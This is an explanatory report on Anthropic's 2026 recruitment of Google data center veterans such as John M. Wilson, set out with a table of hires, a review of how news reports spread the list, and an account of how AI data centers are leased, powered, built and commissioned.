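# Google's loss of data center and infrastructure staff to Anthropic

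## What was reported in October 2026, and what does a reader need to know first?

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has hired John M. Wilson, who had led data center design and construction at Google. Udinmwen (2026), in *Google's head of data center design has jumped ship to Anthropic*, reported the move for the news site TechRadar on October 9, 2026. Wilson's new job is to oversee capacity delivery in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (EMEA). Capacity delivery means turning a signed site or lease into working computing power on time. According to the reports, Wilson was one of at least ten people who had moved from Google to Anthropic over most of the year. *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*, in The Decoder, covered early hires in February. *Why has Anthropic Hired Google Leader in Data Centre Push?*, published by Construction Digital by the start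 of June, already named most of the people on the October lists.

### The two companies

Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, makes the Gemini family of AI models. It also runs data centers on four continents, according to SustainabilityHQ's *Data Center Safety Council Welcomes New Member Google*. When it opened a site at Winschoten in the Netherlands in November 2025, Google counted 42 cloud regions in its worldwide network, according to Google Cloud's *Google Opens Data Center in Winschoten to Help Power the AI Economy* (2025). Google, Amazon and Microsoft are known in the industry as hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers around the world. They use these data centers partly for their own products and partly to rent out computing power to other firms over the internet, a business known as the cloud.

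Google also designs its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), which the chip company Broadcom helps develop and supply. Many AI developers instead use graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia. For most of the TPU's history, Google kept the chip for its own work. It began seriously marketing TPUs to outside customers only around 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic became the most prominent of those customers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory*.

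Anthropic is five years old and far smaller than Google. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which takes the figure from the company's prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Much of Anthropic's recent growth has come from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

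For most of its history, Anthropic ran Claude almost entirely in other companies' data centers. That began to change in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in the United States. In its confidential draft prospectus, the company described a shift from a cloud-only model toward dedicated data centers and chips that it leases directly, according to *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA.

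### Compute, and how to measure it

Both companies need compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The word also covers the specialized chips, data centers and electricity that supply this power, which is how Hindustan Times defined it in *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense. It cost the company $8.95 billion between January and June 2026, nearly four times the $2.33 billion of the same months in 2025.

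A model needs compute at two stages. Engineers first train it by running enormous quantities of data through it to set its internal values. After release, it needs compute to respond to customers for as long as they send requests, which is called serving or inference. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Tom's Hardware estimated from the prospectus that serving customers took only $2.38 billion of Anthropic's half-year compute bill, while at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

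The two uses can share the same machines. Anthropic rents capacity on Rainier, an Amazon cluster with a million of Amazon's own Trainium 2 chips at sites in three states. Most of those chips handle customers' requests. In the evening, when requests fall off, Anthropic switches some of the chips to training, then pauses the training the next day, according to Albergotti (2025) in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*.

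Companies usually give the size of an AI data center as the electric power it can draw, in megawatts (MW, one million watts) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Chip counts are a poor way to compare data centers because Trainium chips, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs differ in performance. Rainier needs roughly one gigawatt, which would supply about 800,000 American homes at average use.

A single building is usually smaller than that. *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, retells a Financial Times account of River Bend, a Louisiana site that the developer Hut 8 is building for Anthropic to use. About 1,300 people work there day and night, on land that was used for timber and hunting a year earlier. It should open in 2027 with about 245 MW, enough for perhaps 200,000 homes. The Decoder wrote that by February 2026 Anthropic's managers were discussing a much larger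 total of at least 10 GW over several years.

Power draw is an imperfect measure of computing capacity. It shows how much electricity a site can use but not how much useful work the chips do with it, which changes with each new generation of chips. Anthropic does not publish the total gigawatts it uses or the shares of the four chip types it runs (TPUs, Trainium, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD). Outsiders have to piece the total together from separate announcements, some of which are about buildings that do not exist yet.

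### Renting, leasing and owning

An AI company can get hold of a gigawatt in several ways, and news reports often blur them.

An AI company can rent cloud capacity. The provider finds the site, secures the power, constructs the building, installs the chips and keeps everything running, while the customer pays to use the computing capacity over a network. Anthropic made this kind of agreement with Google in October 2025, gaining access to up to one million of Google's TPU chips, with well over a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. Data Center Frontier noted that all of it would be inside Google's own data centers.

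A customer renting at this scale often cannot stop at will. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $111.1 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and it must pay the difference if it uses less. But it can cancel most of its spending on Nvidia-based capacity from Elon Musk's xAI at 90 days' notice, according to CNA.

A company can also lease a powered shell, a building with an electricity supply, from a developer or investor that owns both the building and the land. The tenant decides what goes inside and arranges the chips separately. In October 2026 Anthropic signed such a lease with EverWind, which is developing a data center campus and wind power at Point Tupper in Nova Scotia, as CNA reported in *Anthropic signs lease for first Canadian data center*. Two months earlier, Dina (2026) described a similar but larger partnership in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else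 pays for them*, in which the Australian financial group Macquarie and the Singaporean state investor GIC fund and own the buildings and Anthropic pays rent.

22V Research's *Back Data Infrastructure / Commodities* (2026), a note for investors, put the price of recent deals for compute, with Nvidia's newest chips included, at about $16 million per megawatt per year, compared with about $2 million for a powered shell. At those prices, a site the size of River Bend would cost roughly $3.9 billion a year with chips included, or $490 million a year as a powered shell. Most of the difference would still go to chips, networks and people to run them, which the tenant of a shell has to pay for itself. The tenant can hope to save the provider's profit margin, but in exchange it takes on work and risk that the provider used to carry.

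Finally, a company can own the site outright. It then pays for the land, the building and the machines, and bears the loss if any of them sits idle. Google has long designed and built its own data centers, and Wilson led that work. But hyperscalers also lease large amounts of capacity. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading cloud providers leased more than 7.4 GW of US data center capacity, more than in all of 2024, and Google leased the most after Oracle. Fortune (2025) took these figures from the investment bank TD Cowen.

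Headlines about Anthropic's "own" data centers need some care, because the company controls the chips inside but rents the buildings. Its program, Anthropic Direct, puts these chips in data centers built to its specifications. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) explained that outside partners secure the land and power and then manage the facilities, with Anthropic as tenant. Many of the chips are leased too. The draft prospectus listed about $161.2 billion of equipment leases connected with Broadcom. The program has not replaced the cloud either. Anthropic's compute costs came to $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the Financial Times reported that about half of that went on expensive rented capacity, such as the deals with Musk's SpaceX.

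The choice between these arrangements also determines whose employees do the work. A cloud customer needs engineers who can write software for the provider's chips, but it can leave transformers and building schedules to the provider. A tenant that wants custom buildings has to write the specification, agree on it with the developer and make sure the finished building meets it, so it needs people who have done this before.

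### Infrastructure staff and AI researchers

Those people are infrastructure staff, a term that covers anyone who chooses sites, buys power, designs or constructs buildings, develops chips, or operates the finished data centers. Anthropic's job advertisement *Data Center Design Execution Lead* described its infrastructure team as responsible for "designing, delivering, and scaling the physical compute environments" behind its research and products. The team works with Anthropic's researchers and product groups and with outside engineering and construction firms. In April 2026 The Decoder reported that Anthropic was assembling its first data center team outside the United States, with posts in Europe and Australia. Wilson's EMEA job is part of that expansion.

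Anthropic has also recruited from outside Google. The first members of its energy team included a former US Department of Energy official and an executive from the data center company Stack Infrastructure, along with Sana Ouji, who had spent six and a half years at Google. Some hires who had worked at Google did not come directly from there. Amir Salek, who ran Google's TPU business and delivered its first seven generations of chips, joined Anthropic's compute team in August 2026. He had left Google in 2022 and worked at a private equity firm in between, as Outlook Business noted in *Anthropic Eyes Its Own AI Chips*. Anthropic therefore gained his experience without Google losing an employee in 2026.

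AI researchers, who design and train the models, drew far more attention that year. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reported that two of Google's best-known scientists had announced their departures in the same week in June. Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, was going to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure prediction system AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic. Days later, *Google poised to lose two more senior AI researchers to Anthropic* (Love, Mascarenhas and Metz) reported that two Gemini contributors, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were about to follow Jumper. Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 1.2 percent that day before recovering most of the loss. Demis Hassabis, who heads the research lab Google DeepMind, responded that "we win our fair share of the top talent."

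Google's loss of infrastructure staff differs from its earlier loss of AI researchers. In August 2026 Fortune (2026) published an analysis in which the firm Zeki Data concluded that DeepMind was losing ground in the market for AI talent. Fortune also interviewed current and former staff about the reasons. Some researchers felt that work on Gemini as a product had pushed aside the open-ended science that had brought them to the lab. That is a plausible complaint from a scientist, but it does little to explain why someone who builds data centers would leave. Nor would a count of departing researchers show whether Google can still open its data centers on time.

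Researchers and infrastructure staff depend on each other. Shortly before Shazeer announced the move to OpenAI, Google had reassigned computing power from one of Shazeer's projects to a team in London, according to two people who spoke to Love and colleagues. Even a hyperscaler did not have enough compute for everyone who wanted it, and infrastructure staff add to the supply. The rest of this report is about infrastructure staff and mentions researchers only for comparison.

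### An investor that loses staff to its own investment

Google has a great deal to gain from the success of Anthropic, the competitor that is hiring away its experienced managers. Its stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the price of the November share offering, and Alphabet bought more shares in a private sale alongside the offering. Google also sells Anthropic cloud capacity and TPUs, resells Claude to its own cloud customers and uses Claude itself. It has guaranteed payments for a data center in Louisiana, promising to cover them if the party that owes them cannot. But its shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and its Gemini models compete with Claude for customers.

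Anthropic told investors that the interests of partners in this position "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Google could have the same worry about Anthropic. If Wilson and the others do their jobs well, Anthropic will have more compute to grow with, and Google's shares and TPU sales should benefit. But one purpose of Anthropic Direct is to make Anthropic less dependent on the capacity it rents from Google, and some of the people now working toward that learned the trade by building Google's data centers.

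## Who moved from Google to Anthropic, when, and how is it known?

Journalists have named 12 people who worked on Google's data centers and later joined Anthropic. Udinmwen listed 11 of them, including Wilson, on October 9, 2026. The twelfth, Soheil Farshchian, appeared in an earlier list by Construction Digital, which described Farshchian only as "believed to have joined".

The table puts the 12 in rough order of arrival. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

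| Name | Role at Google | Years at Google | Role at Anthropic | Date of move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Johnson | — | — | Data center electrical lead | October, probably 2025 |
| Peter Sarossy | — | 20 | Data center security engineering | January 2026 |
| Winnie Leung | Executive | More than 20 | Head of data center infrastructure | By February 2026 |
| Brett Rogers | Led data center construction | 6 | — | By February 2026 |
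| Sana Ouji | Data center energy investments and partnerships | 6.5 | Energy lead | By April 21, 2026 |
| Liwen Mao | — | — | Data center design lead | By June 2026 |
| Zach Miller | — | 17 | Data center operations manager | By June 2026 |
| Soheil Farshchian | Data center system architecture lead | — | — | Unconfirmed |
| Scarlett Chen | — | — | — | By October 2026 |
| Mike Brinker | — | — | — | By October 2026 |
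| Asad Malik | — | — | — | By October 2026 |
| John M. Wilson | Led data center design and construction | — | Capacity delivery, EMEA | By October 2026 |

Most of the details about the first eight people come from Construction Digital and The Decoder. "By" marks the latest possible arrival date. Leung, for instance, was already working at Anthropic in February and may have joined well before then. Only Sarossy's month of arrival is reasonably certain.

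Not all of the 12 are engineers. Johnson, Mao and Sarossy have technical jobs, but Rogers led construction and Miller manages operations. Ouji handled energy investments and partnerships at Google, which is closer to finance than to engineering.

### John M. Wilson

TechRadar's headline called Wilson Google's "head of data center design", and according to the reports, Wilson also led construction. These descriptions are less precise than they sound, because Construction Digital had already written that Rogers led data center construction at Google. Rogers was at Anthropic at least seven months before the reports about Wilson. Wilson may have succeeded Rogers, or each may have led part of a very large building program.

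At Anthropic, Wilson is responsible for delivery in one region, where the company's organization is very new. *Anthropic seeks data center leasing deals in Europe and Australia* (2026), published by the trade publication Data Center Dynamics (DCD) on April 20, found the first signs of that organization in job advertisements. The company wanted one person in London and another in Sydney to negotiate leases, according to DCD. The advertisements warned candidates that they would not be joining an established leasing group and would have to work out procedures while making deals.

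Those jobs end roughly where Wilson's begins, once a lease is signed. Within six months, Anthropic had gone from looking for someone to sign European leases to having a manager in charge of the work after signing. Wilson's start date is unclear, since October 9 is only the date of Udinmwen's article.

### How the list grew

Seven of the 11 names had already been in print for at least four months when the October coverage gave the impression of a sudden exodus. TechRadar wrote in its web page title that Google's infrastructure veterans were joining Anthropic "in droves".

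The first two moves became public in February through The Information, a subscription technology news site. Lessin (2026) introduced Anissa Gardizy's story in *Editor's Pick*, a newsletter from the site's founder. Gardizy described a team that included "two former Google executives". The Decoder's summary of her story named Leung and Rogers, along with Tim Hughes from Stack Infrastructure.

In mid-April, DCD reported that many members of the growing team came from Google. Within days, pv magazine's *People on the move* (2026) reported Ouji's appointment as Anthropic's first energy lead. By the start of June, Construction Digital had listed these names together and added Mao, Johnson, Sarossy and Miller, so the new names in October were Chen, Brinker, Malik and Wilson.

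Johnson probably joined Anthropic in October 2025, although the month could be wrong. Udinmwen wrote in an article of October 9, 2026 that Johnson had joined "in October", which most readers would take to mean that same month. But Construction Digital had listed Johnson as Anthropic's electrical lead by the start of June, so the move can't have happened in October 2026.

If Johnson did arrive in October 2025, Anthropic was recruiting an electrical systems specialist before it announced its $50 billion data center plan that November. The 11 moves would then span about a year, averaging slightly less than one a month. This steady recruitment would have begun before most of the press noticed it.

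Later coverage also made Ouji's appointment seem more recent than it was. pv magazine had reported it by April 21, but Darley (2026), in the June issue of Energy Magazine, listed it among the past month's job moves. A print magazine's long lead time may fully explain the discrepancy. Still, anyone who counted Anthropic's hires by article date could have counted Ouji in April, June and October.

Journalists do not seem to have named any further data center hires from Google between October 9 and early December. Anthropic did hire Jasjit Sekhon, a statistician, from Google DeepMind in that period. *谷歌 DeepMind 核心高管再出走，首席战略官跳槽 Anthropic*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Sekhon had been DeepMind's chief strategy officer for about eight months and confirmed the move on X in November. Sekhon is not included in this list because the new job is to help Claude base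 its knowledge and judgments on reliable facts, which is unrelated to buildings or power.

### Where the names come from

Much of the evidence comes from LinkedIn. Construction Digital quoted Ouji's announcement there, and Udinmwen quoted LinkedIn in reporting Wilson's move. LinkedIn is good evidence that a person has changed employer, because colleagues at both companies can see a false claim and object to it. It is weaker evidence of rank, because people write their own job descriptions and "led" can mean anything from running a department to running one project.

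It also makes the list incomplete, because a journalist can easily find a manager who posts about a new job but may never hear of a technician who doesn't. The eleven people with a Google background are therefore a minimum, and senior staff are probably overrepresented among them.

DCD appears to have put together much of the account of a team from individual announcements. Construction Digital's later article gives the same background as DCD's April 20 piece, in the same order: the Google cloud deal, the supply of 3.5 GW of TPUs, then the $50 billion building plan and Google's financial support for it. This strongly suggests that Construction Digital took material from DCD, though it does not prove that the list of names came from DCD too.

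Other articles then repeated the list with few changes. Darley's notice about Ouji opens with the same sentence as Construction Digital's article. Business Chief's *Anthropic’s Power Pivot* repeated the full list of Google hires, including the years Sarossy and Miller had spent there. These articles should count as one source, since nothing in them suggests that anyone checked the names again.

Business Chief dropped the earlier caution about Farshchian and reported the move as fact. It also wrote that Anthropic had "systematically extracted" expertise from Google and might be trying to transplant an entire body of institutional knowledge, but eight names, one of them doubtful, are weak evidence for that.

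The February story changed in a similar way. Gardizy wrote of two former Google executives, but Sherwood News' *Anthropic staffing up to build as much as 10 gigawatts’ worth* referred to "several". In the newsletter, Lessin wrote that the new hires had led construction and engineering at Google "for decades". That might fit Leung, who had worked there for more than 20 years, but Rogers had worked there for six. Lessin also wrote that Anthropic was shifting toward owning data centers, while The Decoder, working from the same story, wrote that Anthropic planned to lease them.

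The source of the October list is harder to establish. DCD seems the most likely source, because it had followed the team since April and its readers work in the industry, but this is a guess. Udinmwen's article remains the earliest clear account of Wilson's move. In the February story, Gardizy's figure of 10 GW came from two people who had spoken with Anthropic's leaders, rather than from public profiles.

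Neither company seems to have commented on Wilson or on the list as a whole. But according to pv magazine, Anthropic announced Ouji's appointment, and Construction Digital credited Anthropic for photographs of two other members of the energy team. Google's silence matters more, because only Google could say when each person left and who took over the work.

The dates of departure matter because a "former Google executive" may have worked elsewhere before joining Anthropic. Ouji clearly moved directly from Google to Anthropic, and the reports present Wilson's move as direct too. The short descriptions of Leung and Rogers don't rule out a job in between. If either had one, Anthropic still gained someone with Google experience, but that person left Google earlier and might have done so for reasons unrelated to Anthropic.

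### Amir Salek

This happened with Amir Salek, the best-known person with a Google background to join Anthropic's compute team in 2026. He is not among the 12 people in the table because his field is chips.

Before joining Google, Salek led a team at Nvidia that designed systems on a chip, which combine the main parts of a computer on one piece of silicon. He joined Google in 2013 and built its custom chip group from scratch, according to *谷歌TPU之父，被Anthropic连夜挖走了* (2026), an article from 新智元, a Chinese outlet that covers AI. After Google, he became a senior managing director at the private equity firm Cerberus Capital Management.

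Anthropic announced the appointment of Amir Salek, a Google chip veteran, on Friday, August 21, 2026 (Bass, 2026, *Anthropic taps Google chip veteran Amir Salek*, Bloomberg). Salek would report to James Bradbury, the head of the compute team, as the company prepared to develop its own chips. Because Anthropic confirmed the appointment, the evidence for Salek's move is firmer than for most of the others in the table.

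新智元's headline says, roughly translated, that Anthropic had poached the father of Google's TPU overnight, and the article treats Salek's hiring as a raid on Google. But the article also says he left Google in 2022.

The appointment may still matter to Google, because a major customer for its TPUs now employs someone who knows firsthand how Google developed them. Outsiders cannot easily judge how useful that knowledge is after four years away, since chip designs change quickly but experience in building a design team stays useful for longer.

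### The hires from elsewhere

Anthropic also hired infrastructure staff from outside Google, including Ouji's two named colleagues on the energy team. Hughes, who joined in February, had been chief development officer at Stack Infrastructure. Ariel Horowitz, who joined in March, had been deputy director of grid modernization at the US Department of Energy.

Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that Hughes had spent over eight years in senior data center jobs at Meta before his six years at Stack. Haranas gave his title at Anthropic as head of energy, leasing and land, but Business Chief wrote that Ouji had been appointed to lead the energy team. The two titles overlap, and the reports do not make clear who answers to whom.

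Anthropic's head of infrastructure, Eric Boyd, came from Microsoft after 17 years there. Boyd had overseen more than 1,500 people in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as well as the computing infrastructure that ran Anthropic's models on Azure. Ross Nordeen, a co-founder of xAI who had earlier built supercomputing capacity at Tesla, joined Anthropic in May, saying the aim was to "focus on compute".

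With these two appointments, Anthropic has hired experienced people from at least three of the companies that supply it with compute. Like Google, Microsoft has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with cloud capacity, and xAI rents it computing power. Google stands out for the number of people it has lost.

Anthropic has also hired from Meta. Oladimeji (2026), in *Meta Veteran Sham Parmar Joins Anthropic Supply Chain Operations*, reported in June that Parmar had moved after eight years of buying power, cooling and network equipment for Meta. Parmar now leads the supply of power and cooling equipment for Anthropic's data centers. Other Meta employees had joined Anthropic during layoffs at Meta, though Oladimeji did not say how many. People who leave during layoffs are much easier to recruit than managers whom an employer wanted to keep.

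新智元 reported that Clive Chan moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in June. Chan had been the second hardware employee on OpenAI's chip team and an early member of the project behind its Jalapeno chip. That article is the only source for the details of Chan's role, and its treatment of Salek gives some reason for caution.

### What share came from Google

By a rough count, the reports name 19 people who joined Anthropic to work on its buildings, energy, computing infrastructure or chips. Thirteen of them, about two thirds, had worked at Google, if Farshchian and Salek are included. The other six are Hughes, Horowitz, Boyd, Nordeen, Parmar and Chan.

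The true share is probably lower than two thirds, because that figure reflects press coverage more than the makeup of the team. Departures of Google veterans are newsworthy, and journalists who had reported one looked for more. A construction manager who joins from a building contractor is unlikely to appear in any article, and the count omits the unnamed hires from Meta. On the energy team, the one small group whose early members are all named, one in three came from Google. The evidence supports little more precise than DCD's phrase, "a large number".

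No total for the team is available either. Anthropic has not published one, and any count would depend on which jobs are included. Boyd's work includes the software and systems that run the models, and Salek's concerns chips that do not exist yet, so a count of only the people who plan, build and operate data centers would leave both out.

The number also keeps changing. In November 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a specialist to secure natural gas for its data centers in the United States and Canada, at a salary of $320,000 to $405,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic offers up to $405,000 salary for unusual job*. Candidates needed at least eight years of experience in pipelines, gas marketing or fuel purchasing, so they were more likely to come from the gas industry than from Google.

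## What work do these people do?

The people who moved to Anthropic work on different stages of building data centers, from bare land to chips running an AI model. The industry calls this sequence "dirt to delivery". Anthropic's job advertisement for a *Data Center Capacity Delivery Manager* uses the phrase for everything from permits and planning through construction to commissioning (testing power, cooling and controls before a data center opens) and handover.

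Several companies usually share the work of building and running a data center. The US law firm Foley & Lardner's *2026 Data Center Survey Report* distinguishes financiers, developers who secure land and manage construction, equipment providers, operators who run the finished site, and tenants. Google does much of this work itself, while Anthropic's staff mostly specify and check what other companies build.

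The table matches each step to roles from Anthropic's job advertisements. The steps overlap in practice. For example, a buyer often has to order transformers before the designers have finished designing the building.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Anthropic role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site and lease | Land, permits, a developer's offer | A signed lease | Capacity delivery manager |
| Grid connection and power | Grid studies, power contracts, generators | Megawatts from a fixed date | Energy lead |
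| Building and cooling design | The chips' heat output, local climate | Drawings and specifications | Mechanical engineer, controls engineer |
| Electrical design | The chips' power needs, the grid connection | A layout from substation to rack | Electrical engineer |
| Procurement | Specifications, construction schedule | Equipment on site | Supply chain lead, delivery manager |
| Construction | Drawings, equipment, contractors | A finished building | Capacity delivery manager |
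| Commissioning | A finished building, test scripts | A building ready for computers | Design execution lead |
| Operations | A tested building, servers | Working compute | Facility and hardware operations staff |
| Physical security | Plans, guards, locks, checks on machines | A site that protects its contents | Data center security engineer |
| Financing schedule | Contracts, milestones, progress reports | Payments that match the work | Technical program manager |

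### Land and power

A developer looks for land that can get permits and is near a strong electricity grid, which can take years. Before Anthropic commits to a site, a capacity delivery manager checks the deal, from the letter of intent (a preliminary agreement) to the lease. Anthropic's *Senior Data Center Capacity Delivery Manager* calls this person the "gatekeeper" who confirms that the site meets the company's planning, technical and business requirements. A mistake at this stage is hard to undo, because a tenant that signs for a site without a firm date for power may end up renting a building without electricity.

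Access to power often determines when a site can open. A large data center connects to the high-voltage grid through a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. The grid operator first studies whether its lines can carry the extra load. The developer or tenant then signs a contract to buy the electricity.

Early in 2026, Ann Davis Vaughan, a columnist at The Information, visited a site in Hereford, Texas, where the energy developer Intersect had secured a 1 GW grid connection. No comparable connections would be available until new transmission lines opened years later. Google had agreed in December 2025 to buy Intersect for $4.75 billion, several times as much per gigawatt as Amazon paid for a bankrupt solar project. Vaughan thought the premium made sense because Google was also buying land, permits and a place near the front of the line for equipment.

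A company can generate its own power instead, but the wait for a large gas turbine is five to seven years. Many developers have therefore looked for power that somebody else had already arranged. In a later column for The Information, Vaughan wrote that Microsoft took over an unused substation in Wisconsin, which a utility had built for a Foxconn screen factory that never opened. Elon Musk's xAI generates electricity with refurbished engines from Boeing 747s and 767s. Another developer's power company ordered boilers and steam turbines adapted from coal plants because the usual gas turbines were on back order.

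Sana Ouji took the job of energy lead at Anthropic. The company advertised for someone to secure several hundred megawatts of power at a time and to deal with utilities, grid operators and regulators in several jurisdictions.

### Designing the building

Engineers design an AI data center from the chips outward. They start with how much power each rack, or cabinet of servers, will draw, because nearly all of that power turns into heat.

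AI racks draw far more power than ordinary ones. The typical rack drew about 11 kilowatts on average across 679 data centers, according to *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026). Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a 1 GW site with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to hold up to 3,557 racks, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. That is about 280 kilowatts per rack, including each rack's share of the power for cooling. Air cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips.

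At Anthropic, a senior mechanical engineer is responsible for cooling, plumbing and fire protection from the first concept to commissioning. Outside engineering firms produce the detailed drawings, and the engineer directs and reviews their work. A controls engineer works on the systems that run the liquid cooling and other equipment, according to Anthropic's *Data Center Controls Engineer*.

The electrical engineer plans how power gets from the grid to the rack. The job in Anthropic's posting *Data Center Electrical Engineer* includes working on the substation, talking with local utilities and looking for additional equipment suppliers "in a constrained market".

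This engineer also decides how much backup to install. In the Uptime survey, 44 percent of respondents mostly used a complete duplicate of their power equipment, and another 40 percent mostly had one spare unit. Full duplication protects better, but it requires more of the machines that are hardest to buy. An AI company may accept less backup for training than for serving customers, because it can restart a training run from a saved copy.

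Design usually takes several months, and a change of chip is a common cause of delay. If the new chips need more power per rack than planned, engineers may have to redraw the cooling pipes and electrical layout.

#### Power usage effectiveness

Some of a data center's power runs pumps, fans and chillers, and some is lost as heat in the electrical equipment. Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0.

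Donnellan and colleagues found an average power usage effectiveness (a data center's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment) of 1.52 across 644 respondents. New buildings routinely reach 1.3 or lower where the climate is suitable for cooling with outside air or evaporating water.

Suppose a site has a supply of 1,000 MW. About 909 MW reaches the computers if the PUE is 1.1, compared with about 769 MW if it is 1.3. The better design therefore provides another 140 MW to the computers without a new grid connection. That is more than half the size of River Bend, Anthropic's site in Louisiana.

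The real gain could be smaller or larger. PUE is usually an annual average, but a grid connection has to supply enough power for the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling needs the most. PUE also doesn't count water use, so a site can improve its PUE by evaporating more water.

### Buying the equipment

Some equipment, known in the industry as long-lead items, takes so long to arrive that its delivery date shapes the whole project. These items include transformers, generators and switchgear, the large switches that direct and cut off power.

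At a transformer factory that Vaughan visited in Memphis, new customers faced a four-year wait. Such a factory cannot double its output by hiring for a few months. Its workers train for years to wind copper within a millimeter of the specified path, and the factory then tests each large transformer against simulated lightning.

Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) found that manufacturers' lead times were the most common major challenge for data center organizations. Forty-two percent of the 318 respondents, who could each choose two answers, named lead times.

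Anthropic has divided this work among several jobs. Anthropic's *Supply Chain Lead, Data Center Infrastructure* describes a job building the supply chain function "from the ground up", including buying steel and mechanical and electrical equipment. A delivery manager then follows each item from the purchase order to the loading dock. Anthropic describes the aim as making sure equipment never delays a site's opening.

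A third job is dealing with unproven equipment. Anthropic says that much of the power and cooling equipment for its next campuses is new to the market, new to the supplier, or needed in volumes the supplier has never shipped. Its examples include large batteries and solid-state transformers, which use electronics to convert voltage. New equipment may help a company avoid a four-year wait, but it also brings faults that nobody has seen before.

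### Construction and commissioning

A large data center commonly takes about two years to build, though the time varies widely with its size and design. River Bend seems to be on a similar schedule. Builders can save time by finishing one hall while still working on the next. Late equipment, design changes and a shortage of electricians often cause delays.

Some companies have added GPUs without constructing new buildings. Meta sent engineers into five older data centers to replace ordinary servers with GPUs, which took only months. It also put GPUs in tents like those used for sporting events.

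Anthropic's senior capacity delivery managers spend at least 60 percent of their time on building sites. They have no large staff of their own. The landlord employs the developer, the developer employs the main contractor, and the contractor hires the electricians and pipefitters. Anthropic's manager has to persuade all of them to work faster without reducing site safety or the quality of the building. The company asks for at least ten years of experience for this job and five for the less senior version. John M. Wilson now oversees this kind of work in EMEA.

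The next stage is commissioning, in which engineers test each machine alone and then test the systems together. With large electric heaters in place of the computers, they cut the grid supply and check that the backup power starts and the coolant keeps moving. Commissioning a large site can take weeks or months.

OpenAI's own staff lead commissioning at the campuses it builds, while outside firms provide the engineers for inspections and tests. Anthropic's design execution lead reviews the test scripts and final reports. Because commissioning comes near the end of a project, any earlier delay puts pressure on managers to shorten it.

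That can be a costly way to recover lost time. In the Uptime survey, 56 percent of the 85 respondents who described a recent damaging outage blamed power. Among those with such an incident, 89 percent thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. People tend to find failures more preventable in hindsight, but the answers suggest that expensive backup equipment also needs people who know how to set it up and test it.

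### Running the site

Once the building passes its tests, the servers arrive, starting a stage of work that lasts as long as the site does. Anthropic expects its hardware operations staff to oversee the contractors who install and test the machines, hand them over for use and repair them later. Separate facility staff look after the building's power and cooling, and Anthropic wants them to have at least ten years of experience.

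Operators can also get more computing from a site after it opens. Anthropic advertised for an engineer to improve how its TPUs and GPUs share power and cooling. Since the chips rarely all draw their maximum power at once, careful control may let a site run more of them on the same supply.

### The schedule and the cost of delay

A financing schedule connects all these steps. Lenders usually release money as a project reaches agreed milestones. The tenant has one date for rent to begin and another for the chips to arrive. If the substation is late, those dates may stay the same.

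A technical program manager is partly responsible for coordinating project dates. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Data Center Infrastructure* describes someone who tracks the schedule across several sites, monitors equipment with long delivery times and holds partners to their contracts. Google has similar staff, including John Sammon, who oversees program governance and cost control in EMEA and the Asia-Pacific region. In Linesight's *Influential Leaders Series* (2025), Sammon said that Google now had to manage changes, costs and schedules at a speed he had not seen before.

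Delay is expensive mainly because of the chips. OODA Loop's *Anthropic, Google sign on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal*, an October 2025 news summary, put the cost of a 1 GW data center at about $50 billion, including roughly $35 billion for chips.

*How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), from Investing.com, gives other estimates of the total cost of a gigawatt of capacity, with about $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50 billion to $60 billion from Nvidia itself. Foxconn's more recent estimate is up to $47 billion. At Foxconn's price of $9.1 million each, racks would account for about $32 billion of that, or 69 percent.

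The estimates may define a gigawatt of capacity differently. In its cost model, the research group Epoch AI counts only the power capacity of the computing equipment. With a PUE (the ratio of a site's total power to its computing power) of 1.3, a site with 1 GW of computing equipment would need a supply of 1.3 GW.

Suppose a site has $35 billion of chips and its owner writes off their cost evenly over five years, or $7 billion a year. If the building opens three months late while the chips sit in storage, the chips lose about $1.75 billion in value, or $19 million a day, before anyone uses them.

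The result depends on the assumptions. Goldman Sachs puts the useful life of AI chips at four to six years, which would give about $1.5 billion to $2.2 billion. Bernstein's lower cost estimates, with compute hardware at 58 percent of the total, would give about $1 billion. The owner would also lose less if it could delay the chip delivery or send the chips to another site.

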